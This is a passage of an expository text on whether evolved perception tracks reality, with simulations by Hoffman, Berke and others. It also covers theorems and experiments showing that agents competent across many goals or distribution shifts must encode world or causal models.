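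Prakash and colleagues answer that they put both strategies into this framework only to compare them fairly. They take the result as a reason to give up the idea that perception infers states of the objective world. In their view, the brain instead makes inferences about its own perceptual representations, which need not share any structure with the world. An animal could also inherit a preference for B without calculating anything.

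An inherited preference works as long as the payoffs stay the same. Suppose the payoff of food 1 falls from 20 to 0, so that F(A) is now 3.5 and F(B) is 2.6. An animal that knows what A and B indicate can switch to A as soon as it learns that food 1 is worthless, while an animal that inherited only the preference will keep choosing B. Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem also covers changing payoffs, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any moment. But this assumes that the fitness-only animal can recalculate its averages, which requires the probabilities of the foods.

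### Goals that change while perception stays the same

Berke and colleagues tested what happens when an animal has many goals. They point out that a person may treat a stick as firewood one minute and as a weapon the next, but the stick looks the same both times. Similarly, the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. If goals can't alter perception, the same way of perceiving has to serve every goal.

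Berke and colleagues simulated a resource that came in 11 amounts. Each agent had a fixed rule for seeing every amount as red or green, and a population of 1,000 agents started with random rules. In each of 100 rounds, an agent saw between 2 and 11 of the amounts, knew which payoffs currently applied, worked out which colour was worth more on average, and chose a resource of that colour. Agents left offspring in proportion to their total payoff. Offspring inherited their parent's rule, except that each amount's colour had a 0.1% chance of switching. The researchers excluded payoffs that only rose or only fell with the amount, since these automatically favour true perception.

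They tested nine different numbers of goals, running 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each. With one goal, the most common rule at the end preserved order in only 8% of simulations, much as Hoffman's results would suggest. The figure was 12% with five goals, passed 50% by 200 goals, and reached 97% with 2,000. With 2,000 goals, 82% of all agents split the amounts almost evenly, five in one colour and six in the other.

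Veridical rules can win even when an animal has only two goals, if those goals differ enough. In a further set of simulations with two goals, veridical rules won about 10% of the time when the two payoff curves were almost identical, 91% when the curves overlapped by half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth.

If the frog lays eggs and hunts salty-water prey equally often, grouping the levels by their payoff for eggs and grouping them by amount both earn 6.25 on average. If it also hunts fresh-water larvae a third of the time, grouping by amount earns 6.7 and grouping by payoff for eggs earns 5.8. But if the third goal instead had payoffs of 0, 10, 0 and 10 across the four levels, all three ways of pairing the levels would earn 5.8. More goals therefore favour an ordered perception only if similar amounts usually have similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues state this assumption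 explicitly, and argue that without it there would be little reason to perceive the amount at all.

They also accept that their argument is conditional. Some psychologists believe that goals change what people see. If so, a person could switch between several interfaces, each false in a different way. An animal that could perceive more dimensions than it had goals might likewise devote one dimension to each goal.

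#### When the senses don't know the goal

Martínez gives another reason for the senses to report amounts. In Hoffman's models, the agent's perception depends on a single cue, and its action depends only on that perception. In Martínez's model, which is based on bark beetles, the agent has two possible responses, and which is better depends on the context. The part of the agent that perceives the cue has no information about the context, so it can't determine which response would be more useful. The agent does best if that part reports the cue accurately and a later stage uses both the cue and the context to choose a response.

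The argument applies widely, because animals often combine information from different senses and from memory. A bat uses the positions of things around it to catch moths, avoid branches and get back to its roost. If its hearing gave it only a measure of how good each place was for catching moths, it would have trouble avoiding branches.

*Between Interface and Truth* (Dalla Riva, 2026) reports a related argument from the psychologist Barton Anderson. Animals have to keep many quantities, such as salt, within limits. Too little salt and too much are equally bad but call for opposite actions, so an animal that sees both as the same colour knows that something is wrong but not whether to seek salt or avoid it.

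#### A proof for many goals

In 2012 Hoffman and his colleague Manish Singh considered whether perception would become more veridical as goals multiplied. They saw no principled reason why it should, but left the question open until someone had studied detailed models. Dalla Riva provides a mathematical answer for an animal whose perception is the same for every goal. He judges perception by how accurately the animal can estimate payoffs from its percepts. The cost of giving two states the same percept then depends on

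the average over goals of (payoff of one state − payoff of the other)²

For a frog that only lays eggs, this figure is zero for levels 1 and 4, so the frog can see them as the same colour without doing any worse. If the frog spends half its time hunting salty-water prey, the figure for levels 1 and 4 rises to half of 10², or 50, and no pair has a figure of zero. This frog should distinguish all four levels if it has enough percepts. With only two, it has to merge some levels, and the best choice depends on how often each goal comes up and how much is at stake.

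Dalla Riva calls the result "ecological veridicality", because the animal preserves exactly the distinctions that matter to its way of life. Hoffman's theorem describes the special case of a single goal. But the proof concerns only which states the animal can tell apart, so the percepts don't have to resemble the amounts or be in the same order.

### When less information pays

In *When Does Less Information Pay?* (November 2026), Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues listed every case in a very small world. The world has four equally likely states, which an agent can group in 15 ways. There are three yes-or-no tasks, one for each way of dividing the four states into two pairs. For the frog's pools, the questions would be whether the level is 3 or 4, whether it is 2 or 4, and whether it is 2 or 3. The score is the share of correct answers when the agent responds as well as its grouping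 allows.

An agent that sees levels 1 and 2 as one percept and levels 3 and 4 as another gets one bit of information, and always gets the first task right. An agent that confuses levels 1 and 3 but recognises 2 and 4 gets 1.5 bits on average, yet gets the same task right only 75% of the time.

To find out how common such cases are, they compared every pair of groupings on the three tasks and on every equal mixture of those tasks. They also compared 181 "modules", each of which combines a grouping with a sensory filter and a limit on the number of categories, so many groupings appear more than once.

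| Result of the comparison | Groupings | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| Less information, higher score | 60 | 7,344 |
| More information, higher score | 296 | 51,891 |
| Different information, same score | 211 | 23,673 |
| Same information | 168 | 31,122 |
| Total | 735 | 114,030 |

More information went with a higher score about five times as often as with a lower one among groupings, and seven times as often among modules. These ratios describe only this list of cases and depend on how the cases are counted. When Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues swapped one grouping for another but held the agent's responses fixed, the grouping with less information scored higher 792 times, as did the grouping with more. The tie results from the method, because the list includes every set of responses along with its exact opposite.

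Another of their results doesn't depend on the counting. They split the categories in some groupings further, which adds distinctions without removing any. The finer grouping scored higher than the coarser one in 90 of 135 comparisons and equalled it in the other 45. It never scored lower because an agent can ignore a distinction it doesn't need. So an agent never gains accuracy just by losing detail. A less informative perception can win only if it keeps more useful distinctions or uses fewer resources.

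Both reasons appear in the 2010 simulations. The truth agents lost when the penalty for gathering extra information was too large. The critical realists lost to interface agents with the same number of colours because their colours marked less useful distinctions.

### Hoffman's replies

Some critics say Hoffman has refuted only extreme versions of veridical perception that no researcher holds. He replies in Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception* that the simulations covered an exhaustive classification of what "veridical" could mean, and that no version can compete with an interface sufficiently tuned to fitness. The classification does include modest versions, such as the order-preserving one. But the simulations tested each kind of perception on only one goal at a time, and an exhaustive classification doesn't fix that. Berke and colleagues also got a different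 result using Hoffman's own definition of "veridical".

Others have suggested that an interface is still truthful because it accurately represents fitness. Hoffman denies this too, in a reply to the philosopher Jonathan Cohen in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019). He says that percepts accurately represent neither fitness nor objective features of the world, and are just good enough to beat the competition. His claim seems right about evolution, but it weakens the case against veridical perception. If perception only has to beat actual competitors, veridical perception could survive wherever no better-tuned rival arose.

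The simulations don't provide enough support for Hoffman's boldest claim, that space, time and objects are only icons. The simulated worlds contain real quantities in a real order, and only the way of perceiving them evolves. The simulations do show that usefulness alone doesn't guarantee that percepts resemble their causes. Dalla Riva's result is compatible with this, since it allows any labels for the states an animal needs to tell apart. But the labels hardly matter for a world model. If the frog perceived salty pools as sweet-smelling and fresh ones as loud, it could still predict correctly what would happen if it moved to a saltier pool.

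### Which conditions favour which perception

Perception tuned to payoff does best for an animal that can have only a few percepts and has either one goal or several that require the same distinctions. Berke and colleagues suggest that a dung beetle may have only one goal for its ball of dung. Such an animal is vulnerable if its surroundings change. Male jewel beetles in Australia, for example, found mates by looking for something brown, shiny and dimpled, which worked until people discarded beer bottles with the same features. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?* (2023), Angelucci, Fano and colleagues argue that Hoffman's models neglect environmental change, and that partly accurate perception does better once the models include it.

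Perception that tracks the amounts themselves does best when an animal's goals vary, its perception can't change with them, and similar amounts have similar effects. Humans meet the first condition more clearly than any other animal, and probably meet the others for many things they see and handle. Having many percepts and information that takes little effort to gather also helps, because an animal can then keep the distinctions each goal requires without giving up others.

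None of these conditions gives an animal an accurate model of causes. The frog with four percepts sees exactly how salty each pool is, but it may not know that evaporation makes pools saltier. It would need to know this only if one of its goals depended on evaporation, such as choosing a pool that will still suit its eggs in a week.

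## Working out what an agent must model to reach many goals

An agent with longer-term goals, like the frog choosing a pool for next week, may need to know more about how its environment works. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent does well at enough goals that take several steps, an observer can set it goals, watch its choices and work out from them how the environment responds to its actions. The agent's policy must then contain that information, even if nobody built a model into it. This result counts against the hope, shared by Brooks, of getting flexible behaviour without learning a model.

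The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. It also assumes that the environment's rules don't change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of transition probabilities, where each probability, P, is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

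### Depth and failure rate

The simplest goals are to reach some state or take some action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues build larger goals by combining simple ones in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in eight steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so the robot's goal has a depth of eight.

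The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If δ is 0.1, the agent's chance of success is at least 90% of the best achievable, for every goal up to the stated depth. If the best possible robot gets the machine repaired or reported 60% of the time, this one must do so at least 54% of the time. The definition requires only competence, so the agent doesn't have to satisfy Savage's conditions for consistent preferences.

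### Turning choices into probabilities

Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot presses a button, then shuts again. We want to find that 70% from the robot's choices alone. We ask the robot either to beep, then press the button ten times with the door opening at most k times, or to flash a light, then press ten times with the door opening more than k times. After its first action, the robot can only keep pressing and can't control how often the door opens, so the first action shows which option it has chosen.

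If k is 6, the first option has a 35% chance of success and the second 65%, so the best robot flashes. If k is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it beeps. We raise k from zero until the robot first beeps, which happens at 7, and estimate P as (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. Each press adds two sub-goals (get to the door and press, then see the right result) and the opening signal adds one, so a goal with ten presses has depth 21.

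A less competent robot gives us a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.1, it must still switch at 7, because choosing the worse option on either side would lower its chance of success too much. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and our estimate could be anything from 0.55 to 0.75. More presses make the estimate more precise, because the share of presses that open the door settles closer to 70%.

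Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.105 at n = 51 and 0.033 at n = 501.

Even an agent that usually fails must have a good model if its goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but the bound still falls to 0.105 at n = 451. For rare events, the bound can be loose relative to their probability. If P is 0.01, the bound at n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is 0.021, about twice P. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still be competent by this definition, which would be worrying if the event were dangerous, such as a fire.

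The theorem avoids two weaknesses of the older results about regulators and preferences. Conant and Ashby's definition counted a nailed-shut hatch as a model, but a fixed response like that would fail here, because a robot that always beeps does badly whenever flashing is much better. The procedure also recovers the environment's real probabilities, to within the error, whereas Savage's theorem yields beliefs that may be false. Richens and colleagues add that the procedure can instead recover the agent's own beliefs if we assume the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model.

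### The experiment

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could have at most five different results. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. The procedure saw only the agents' choices. It used a simpler kind of goal than the door example, asking each agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. The table gives the mean error in the recovered probabilities:

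| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Beyond a depth of 50, harder questions brought little improvement, probably because there was no more knowledge to extract from the agents. In 500 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action only about five times.

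All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee, which requires a failure rate below 1 on every goal, doesn't cover them. The procedure still worked well on average. But these agents planned with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can extract a model an agent already has. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one, and the proof is the only support for that claim.

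### Immediate outcomes and single rewards

An agent that cares only about what happens at the next step needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if it chooses perfectly for every goal of this kind, its choices place no limit on any transition probability. The same choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects. For example, a robot that wants a door open now needs to know only that the left button is more likely to work than the right, whether the chances are 70% and 60% or 7% and 6%.

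Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure what we can learn from an agent with one goal, which is to maximise a single reward over time. They start from complete ignorance, treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. If someone then tells us which policy is optimal, we gain exactly

(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

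bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Such an environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy leaves nearly everything about them open.

The proof relies on symmetry. With five actions and 20 states, there are 5²⁰ policies, each assigning one action to every state. If one policy is optimal in some environment, swapping the effects of the actions gives an equally likely environment where another policy is optimal. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, and learning which one is optimal narrows those environments to one part in 5²⁰. The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, but only for agents that are optimal, see the full state, have no memory and never choose at random.

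The result holds even for a reward collected after a single step, provided the agent might start in any state. This is compatible with the theorem on immediate outcomes. An agent can know something real about its environment, such as that the left button works more often than the right, without knowing how often either button works.

A policy for a second reward can add at most 46 more bits, so an observer who wants to learn all 1,900 probabilities needs an agent that can pursue many goals, or goals as elaborate as counting how often a door opens.

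### When the agent can't see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn about hidden states. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses that question and assumes less about the agent's competence. The agent needs low regret only on average across its goals, and it may choose at random. When the agent sees the full state, low average regret is still enough to recover the transition probabilities approximately, on average.

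For agents that see only part of their environment, Nayebi uses bets. The agent bets on whether a fixed series of actions will be followed by a certain observation, then carries out the actions and wins if it was right. Regret is how far the agent's chance of winning falls below the best possible chance, as a share of that best chance.

Suppose a sailor sees a low barometer needle and bets on whether a storm will come. The chance of a storm is 72%, so betting on one wins 72% of the time. A sailor who makes the wrong bet with probability w wins with probability 0.72 − 0.44w, so the sailor's regret is 0.44w/0.72, or about 0.61w. If regret is no more than 5%, w can't be more than about 8%. The same limit on regret constrains w less when the bet is nearly even, and not at all when it is on a fair coin toss.

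An agent with low average regret must therefore bet correctly on most questions where the odds aren't close to even. The questions need to include some where "yes" is clearly right and others where "no" is. Otherwise an agent in a calm climate could do well by always betting against storms.

But an agent can win these bets without modeling the right hidden causes. The rival account of the weather in which the barometer never errs makes the same predictions as the true process, so an agent using it would place the same bets. This kind of competence therefore requires only the predictive distinctions that a predictive state records.

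#### Fair bets and lotteries

Fair bets don't even require the agent to know the exact probabilities of its observations. Nayebi proves this with an environment that has four hidden states and starts in one of two that look the same. From one, the agent will see 0 forever, and from the other it will see 1 forever, whatever it does. Suppose the chance of endless zeros is 60% in one version and 90% in another. In both versions, the agent can bet perfectly by backing any prediction that allows for endless zeros and betting against all others, so it doesn't need to know whether the chance is 60% or 90%.

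We can fix this by offering the agent a choice between betting on an event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. Suppose we offer this choice ten times for the zeros, with tickets that win 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% of the time. An agent that thinks the chance is 60% prefers the bet to six of the tickets, and one that thinks it is 90% prefers the bet to nine. We estimate the agent's probability as the share of tickets it turns down.

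For K evenly spaced tickets, Nayebi proves that the mean squared error is at most

2 × (average regret) + 1/(4K²)

With ten tickets and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 1% raises that limit to 0.15. If the environment has a linear predictive state, enough of these choices also reveal the rules for updating that state.

#### What the agent must remember

Wentworth's theorem about memory, which the sailor with two boats illustrated, assumed an agent that always acted optimally. Nayebi proves a version for agents that are only fairly good. Suppose the sailor reads the barometer at dawn and has to bet on a storm at noon, when the needle is out of view. A sailor who has forgotten the reading must bet the same way whether the needle was low or high. Always betting against a storm gives a regret of 61% after a low needle and zero after a high one, or about 31% on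 average if we test both equally often. Always betting on a storm is worse, and so is any mixture of the two bets. Any sailor with an average regret below 31% must therefore remember something about the needle.

Nayebi also shows that two agents that do nearly perfectly on the same tests, and remember no more than they need, must divide up their past experiences in the same way, though they may label the divisions differently. They agree because they face the same tests, so their agreement does not show that their causal beliefs are true. For example, two sailors could remember the same barometer readings for the same bets while both believed that the needle causes storms.

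### Goals about hidden facts

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that an observer can recover the real transition probabilities between hidden states even from an agent that receives no observations.

The difference comes from the two papers' criteria for success. The agent wins or loses Nayebi's bets according to what it observes, whereas in Cifuentes's theorem it succeeds if the hidden states follow the required sequence, whether or not the agent can tell that they did.

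If the robot at the door were blindfolded, it could still attempt the goal of ten presses by moving and pressing at random. With no time limit, it would eventually reach the door and press the button ten times. Its only important decision would be whether to beep or flash at the start. To choose well for every k, it would have to know how often the door opens, even though it would never find out whether it succeeded.

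Cifuentes acknowledges that this is counterintuitive and notes that the result fails for goals about observations. For example, if every state produces the same observation, an agent can be optimal for all such goals while knowing nothing about the transitions between states. The result might also fail if reaching a goal later counted for less.

Whether an agent must know about hidden causes thus depends partly on whether its goals concern them, as they do for someone launching a colony ship that can never report back. The theorem shows what a competent agent must know, but not how a blindfolded agent could learn it. A designer could supply the probabilities. The agent could also learn them from reports of success or failure, but those reports would be observations, so it would no longer be blindfolded.

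#### Agents that choose at random

Cifuentes also shows that an agent's choices still reveal its environment when it randomises, as long as its failure rate is below one half. The method fails at one half because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always gets at least half the best chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. The error bound is looser for agents that randomise. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.19 at a depth of 51 and 0.046 at a depth of 501, compared with 0.105 and 0.033 for agents that don't randomise.

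For those agents, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between two sequences. Suppose an optimal agent would rather attempt four failures in a row than one success, but one success rather than five failures in a row. Then P is at most (1 − P)⁴ and at least (1 − P)⁵, so P is between about 0.245 and 0.276. With goals like these, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

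### Interventions but not counterfactuals

A transition probability describes what follows an action. If the agent's choice of action counts as an intervention, an observer who recovers these probabilities can also answer questions about do(action). Nayebi explicitly assumes that the choice is an intervention, while allowing for a small mismatch between what follows an action and what the action causes.

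The recovered model may still get the direction of some causal links wrong. Richens and colleagues point out that if two parts of the environment's state change at the same moment, the transition probabilities usually don't determine which one affects the other. An agent can plan perfectly for every goal without this knowledge, though it may need it if the environment's own mechanisms change.

Success at these goals still doesn't show that an agent knows the counterfactuals, as in the weather example with different types of air. Nayebi's simpler case amounts to a machine with two buttons that tosses a hidden fair coin at each press. In one version, a light comes on for heads, whichever button the agent presses. In the other, the left button lights it for heads and the right button for tails. In both versions, each button turns on the light half the time. But if the agent presses left and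 the light comes on, pressing right would also have lit it in the first version but not in the second. An agent could be optimal at every goal in Nayebi's tests without knowing which machine it has. The problem disappears if no outcome depends on chance, because the transitions then determine what each action would have done.

### Agents that are good at some things

The original theorem assumes one failure rate for every goal up to a given depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that real agents are too uneven for this. They prove that no failure rate below 1 holds at every depth for a suboptimal agent that has no memory and never randomises. Small weaknesses compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible at some step will do less than 10% as well as possible at a goal that requires 230 of those steps. The theorem of Richens and colleagues still holds,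 because it fixes the depth in advance, but this result limits how many agents it covers.

Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1, a choice that is very sensitive to P. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, their bound on the error is 0.043 at n = 51, compared with 0.105 from the earlier theorem. But part of their bound doesn't shrink as n grows, so the earlier bound becomes tighter at a depth of about 530.

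The examiner must also know the true probability, or have a good estimate of it, before certifying a transition. The method is therefore useful for auditing an agent in a simulator, but not for learning facts that only the agent knows.

In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door where the agent had passed the check, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent took nearly the best route to the key and door, but often got stuck in loops on its way to the pen and paper. Because the researchers chose these places by comparing the agent with the real maze, the result mainly confirms that the check finds the parts of the maze the agent has learned.

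They also prove that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, an observer can always construct a false model in which the same behaviour looks competent. Someone watching the agent loop through the maze therefore can't tell whether it has a wrong map or plans badly with a correct one.

### Recovering a model and using one

Even if an observer can recover an accurate model from an agent's choices, the agent may not use one. Suppose a robot contains only a table that lists, for each value of k, whether to beep or flash. We can work out from the table that the door opens about 65% of the time, but we do so by reasoning about ten presses and counting openings, and nothing in the robot does this. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

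A capable agent probably isn't just a lookup table, because the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no physical table could list an answer for each. An agent with limited memory needs something more compact, and a model it can plan with is an obvious candidate. But this is an argument about efficiency and isn't part of the proofs, which need only a small set of goals for each transition. Researchers have to look inside a particular agent to find out how it makes its choices.

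The assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other also excludes some of the most important facts about an environment, such as the risk of irreversible harm. The proof relies on goals that repeat the same action dozens or hundreds of times to show that the agent knows the odds of an outcome. A sailor can leave harbour that often, but he can't show that he knows the risk of a fatal shipwreck this way, because the first wreck would end the trials.

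Finally, Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test. For example, the sailor's bets on one barometer and the weather don't distinguish the true process from its rival. Adding a fair bet on whether a second barometer will agree with the first wouldn't help. Agreement has a 90.5% chance in one process and a 100% chance in the other, so the sailor should bet on it in both. To distinguish them, the sailor would have to choose between a bet on agreement and a lottery ticket with, say, a 95% chance of winning.

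## Working out what an agent must model when its environment changes

The theorem about agents with many goals assumes that the environment's rules stay the same. They change for a sailor whose barometer rusts, or a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a new drug. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent can keep choosing well under any of a large enough set of such changes, with no time to relearn, it must have learned the causes of whatever it cares about, including causes it can't see.

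### The umbrella

Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers an agent's utility by 0.4, and being caught in a storm without one lowers it by 1. The agent should take the umbrella whenever the chance of a storm is above 40%. If the barometer works, it should take the umbrella when the needle is low (a 72% chance of a storm) and leave it when the needle is high (12%). An agent that thinks the needle causes storms makes the same choices.

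Now suppose the needle sticks at low, and the agent knows it. Storms still come on 31% of days, so the agent should leave the umbrella at home. The mistaken agent expects storms on 72% of days and takes the umbrella. Its loss is 0.4 a day, compared with an average of 0.31 if it had left the umbrella at home, so the mistake adds 0.09 a day.

An observer can learn more by varying the chance that the needle is stuck. Suppose it sticks at low on a random share q of days, and the agent knows q but not which days they are. When it sees a low needle,

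P(storm | needle low) = (0.31q + 0.2315(1 − q)) / (q + 0.32(1 − q))

This falls from 0.72 when q is 0 to 0.31 when q is 1, and drops below 0.4 when q is about 0.53. An agent with the true model stops taking the umbrella at that point, but the mistaken agent keeps taking it at every value of q, because it thinks a low needle causes storms however the needle got there.

An agent that thinks storms move the needle also switches at 0.53, so detecting its mistake requires a second test. Suppose someone produces artificial storms on a random share r of days, and the agent sees a high needle. In the true process, an artificial storm doesn't affect the needle. An agent that thinks storms move the needle would treat the high reading as evidence against any storm, natural or artificial, and would start taking the umbrella only at a higher r.

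| Switching point | True process | "Needle causes storms" | "Storms move the needle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stuck days at which the agent stops taking the umbrella on a low reading | 0.53 | never | 0.53 |
| Share of artificial storms at which it starts taking the umbrella on a high reading | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Together, the two tests tell the three models apart from the agent's choices alone.

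### What counts as a change

Richens and Everitt describe such problems with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Chance variables, such as pressure, needle and storm, belong to the environment. A decision variable represents the agent's choice, and a utility variable scores the result. In the umbrella problem, arrows run from pressure to both needle and storm. Another arrow runs from needle to the decision, because the agent sees the needle. Arrows also run from storm and the decision to the utility.

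A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Examples are sticking the needle at low, making the barometer read a fixed amount too high, and wiring it backwards so that low becomes high. "Set the needle according to the pressure" doesn't count, because it would create a circle in an environment where the needle drove the pressure. The observer is trying to discover the direction of the arrows, so the tests must make sense whichever way they point. Richens and Everitt also use mixtures, in which local interventions occur at random with known probabilities, as in the umbrella tests.

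The result depends on two assumptions about the task. First, the agent's decision must not affect anything in the environment that matters to its utility. Carrying an umbrella, for example, doesn't change the weather. Second, there must be no single policy that is best in every possible environment. If carrying an umbrella were no trouble, an agent could take one every day without knowing anything about storms.

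### The theorems

Theorem 1 is about an agent that chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all diagrams that meet the two assumptions, the agent's policies are enough to work out every arrow and every probability among the variables upstream of its utility.

*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the intuition. An agent that can protect its utility against disturbances must know what directly causes changes in that utility and how, then what affects those causes, and so on upstream. The proof follows the same order, using switching points.

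To find the chance of a storm at low pressure, we hide the needle from the agent and tell it that someone will force the pressure low with probability q and otherwise prevent any storm. The overall chance of a storm is then q times the chance at low pressure. The agent starts taking the umbrella at q = 0.5. We know the umbrella is worth taking once the overall chance reaches 0.4, so the chance at low pressure is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If we also hold the needle low or high, the switching point doesn't move, which shows that the needle has no effect of its own.

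For high pressure, we replace the prevented storms with guaranteed ones. The agent switches at q = 2/3, which gives a storm probability of 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so pressure is a cause of storms.

We can even measure the barometer's reliability from the point at which an optimal agent starts taking the umbrella. With probability q, someone forces the pressure low and produces a storm. Otherwise, they force the needle low and prevent storms. An agent that sees a low needle should take the umbrella once q passes 0.41. If the barometer were right only half the time at low pressure, that threshold would be 0.57.

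These tests also distinguish the true process from the rival account in which the barometer never errs. The two matched however the agent pushed the needle. Under the rival account, low pressure brings storms 72% of the time, so an agent using it would switch at 0.56 in the first test instead of 0.5.

Theorem 2 allows for imperfect agents. An agent's regret is the best possible average payoff minus the agent's own. When regret is small, the error in each recovered probability grows at most in proportion to it. The observer may miss some weak causal links but won't add false ones.

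Too narrow a set of tests can miss a mistaken causal model. An agent that thinks the needle causes storms loses only 0.09 a day when the needle sticks, so it would pass a test with a regret limit of 0.1. If someone also prevents storms on a random 40% of days, the true chance of a storm falls to 19%, but the mistaken agent expects 43%, takes the umbrella and loses 0.21, which exceeds the limit.

Theorem 3 is the converse result that an agent with the right causal model, including all common causes, can work out the best policy after any intervention described to it, for any utility that depends on the model's variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, regret grows in proportion to the error.

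#### A test on random environments

Richens and Everitt tested the recovery method on 1,000 random environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other, and an agent with two possible decisions. They gave the method the utility function and the agent's decisions under different interventions, but no observations of the hidden variables. To imitate an imperfect agent, they calculated the best decision and chose randomly between the two whenever the worse one was within the regret limit.

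When the limit was 30% of the difference in payoff between the two decisions, the method still found the right causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers calculated the agents' choices from the true environment instead of training the agents, so the experiment supports the recovery method but gives no evidence about what a trained system would learn.

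### Why past observations aren't enough

An agent can't get this causal knowledge from observation alone, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. By their causal hierarchy theorem, for almost any system, the facts at one of Pearl's levels aren't enough to answer every question at the next level.

One example involves a treatment and two hidden fair coins. In the first version, one coin determines whether a patient takes the treatment and the other determines whether the patient recovers. The treatment has no effect, so half of all patients would recover if everyone took it.

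In the second version, patients take the treatment when their two coins match, and recover if the first coin is heads. The exception is patients with tails and then heads, who would recover if treated but never take the treatment because their coins don't match. Each combination of treatment and recovery again occurs a quarter of the time. But if doctors treated all the patients, three-quarters of them would recover.

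Observations are never enough to answer every question about interventions, in any system. Interventions are occasionally enough to answer every question about counterfactuals, for instance when one variable always copies another, but a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being such an exception.

Causal assumptions can still fill such gaps, and the theorem doesn't imply that agents need causal models. It leaves open whether making good decisions requires far fewer facts than answering every causal question. Richens and Everitt showed that good decisions under enough shifts determine the answers to all interventional questions about the causes of the agent's utility.

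Together, the two results imply that no method that learns only from records of needle readings and storms can guarantee good decisions after every shift, because those records don't show which causes the other. A few readings from the changed environment may help. If someone makes storms more common, and low readings become more common too, then storms probably move the needle.

### New goals and new environments

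Task generalisation means doing well on new goals in the same environment, and domain generalisation means doing well after the environment's mechanisms have changed. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that domain generalisation requires strictly more knowledge than task generalisation. In their example, two variables, X and Y, change at the same moment, so the probabilities an agent needs for planning usually don't show which influences the other.

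Suppose a robot can press a button to start a pump and a fan. When it does, both run 45% of the time, neither runs 45% of the time, and each runs alone 5% of the time. If someone then disables the fan, the pump will still start on 50% of presses if the pump drives the fan, but on only 10% if the fan drives the pump. Suppose the robot could instead turn a hand crank that starts the pump 30% of the time. To choose the better way to start the pump, it now has to know which machine drives the other, although no goal required this while the fan worked.

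Theorem 3 implies that an agent with the full causal model can also handle new goals, provided they concern variables in the model. The umbrella agent's model need not include tides, so the agent would have to learn about them before planning a fishing trip.

The comparison between the two theorems is less clear-cut in general than in the example, because one theorem covers long sequences of actions that change the environment and the other covers single decisions that don't. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent with many goals must have.

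### How far the assumptions reach

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most robots and game players. Richens and Everitt expected their proof to work without this assumption. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since extended the result to agents that change their environment. It also applies the result to settings with several agents and to sequences of decisions where the agent sees only part of the state.

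In an earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the agent is optimal and that the observer already knows the variables immediately around the decision, the arrows among them and the decision's direct effects. One of their diagrams shows a sprinkler controller that takes the month as input and is meant to keep the grass wet without wasting water. The observer would already know every arrow in that diagram and how rain and the sprinkler affect the grass, and would have to recover only the probabilities of the months and of rain in each month. This prior knowledge therefore makes up much of the causal model in a small problem, though less of it in a large one.

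#### Knowing what has changed

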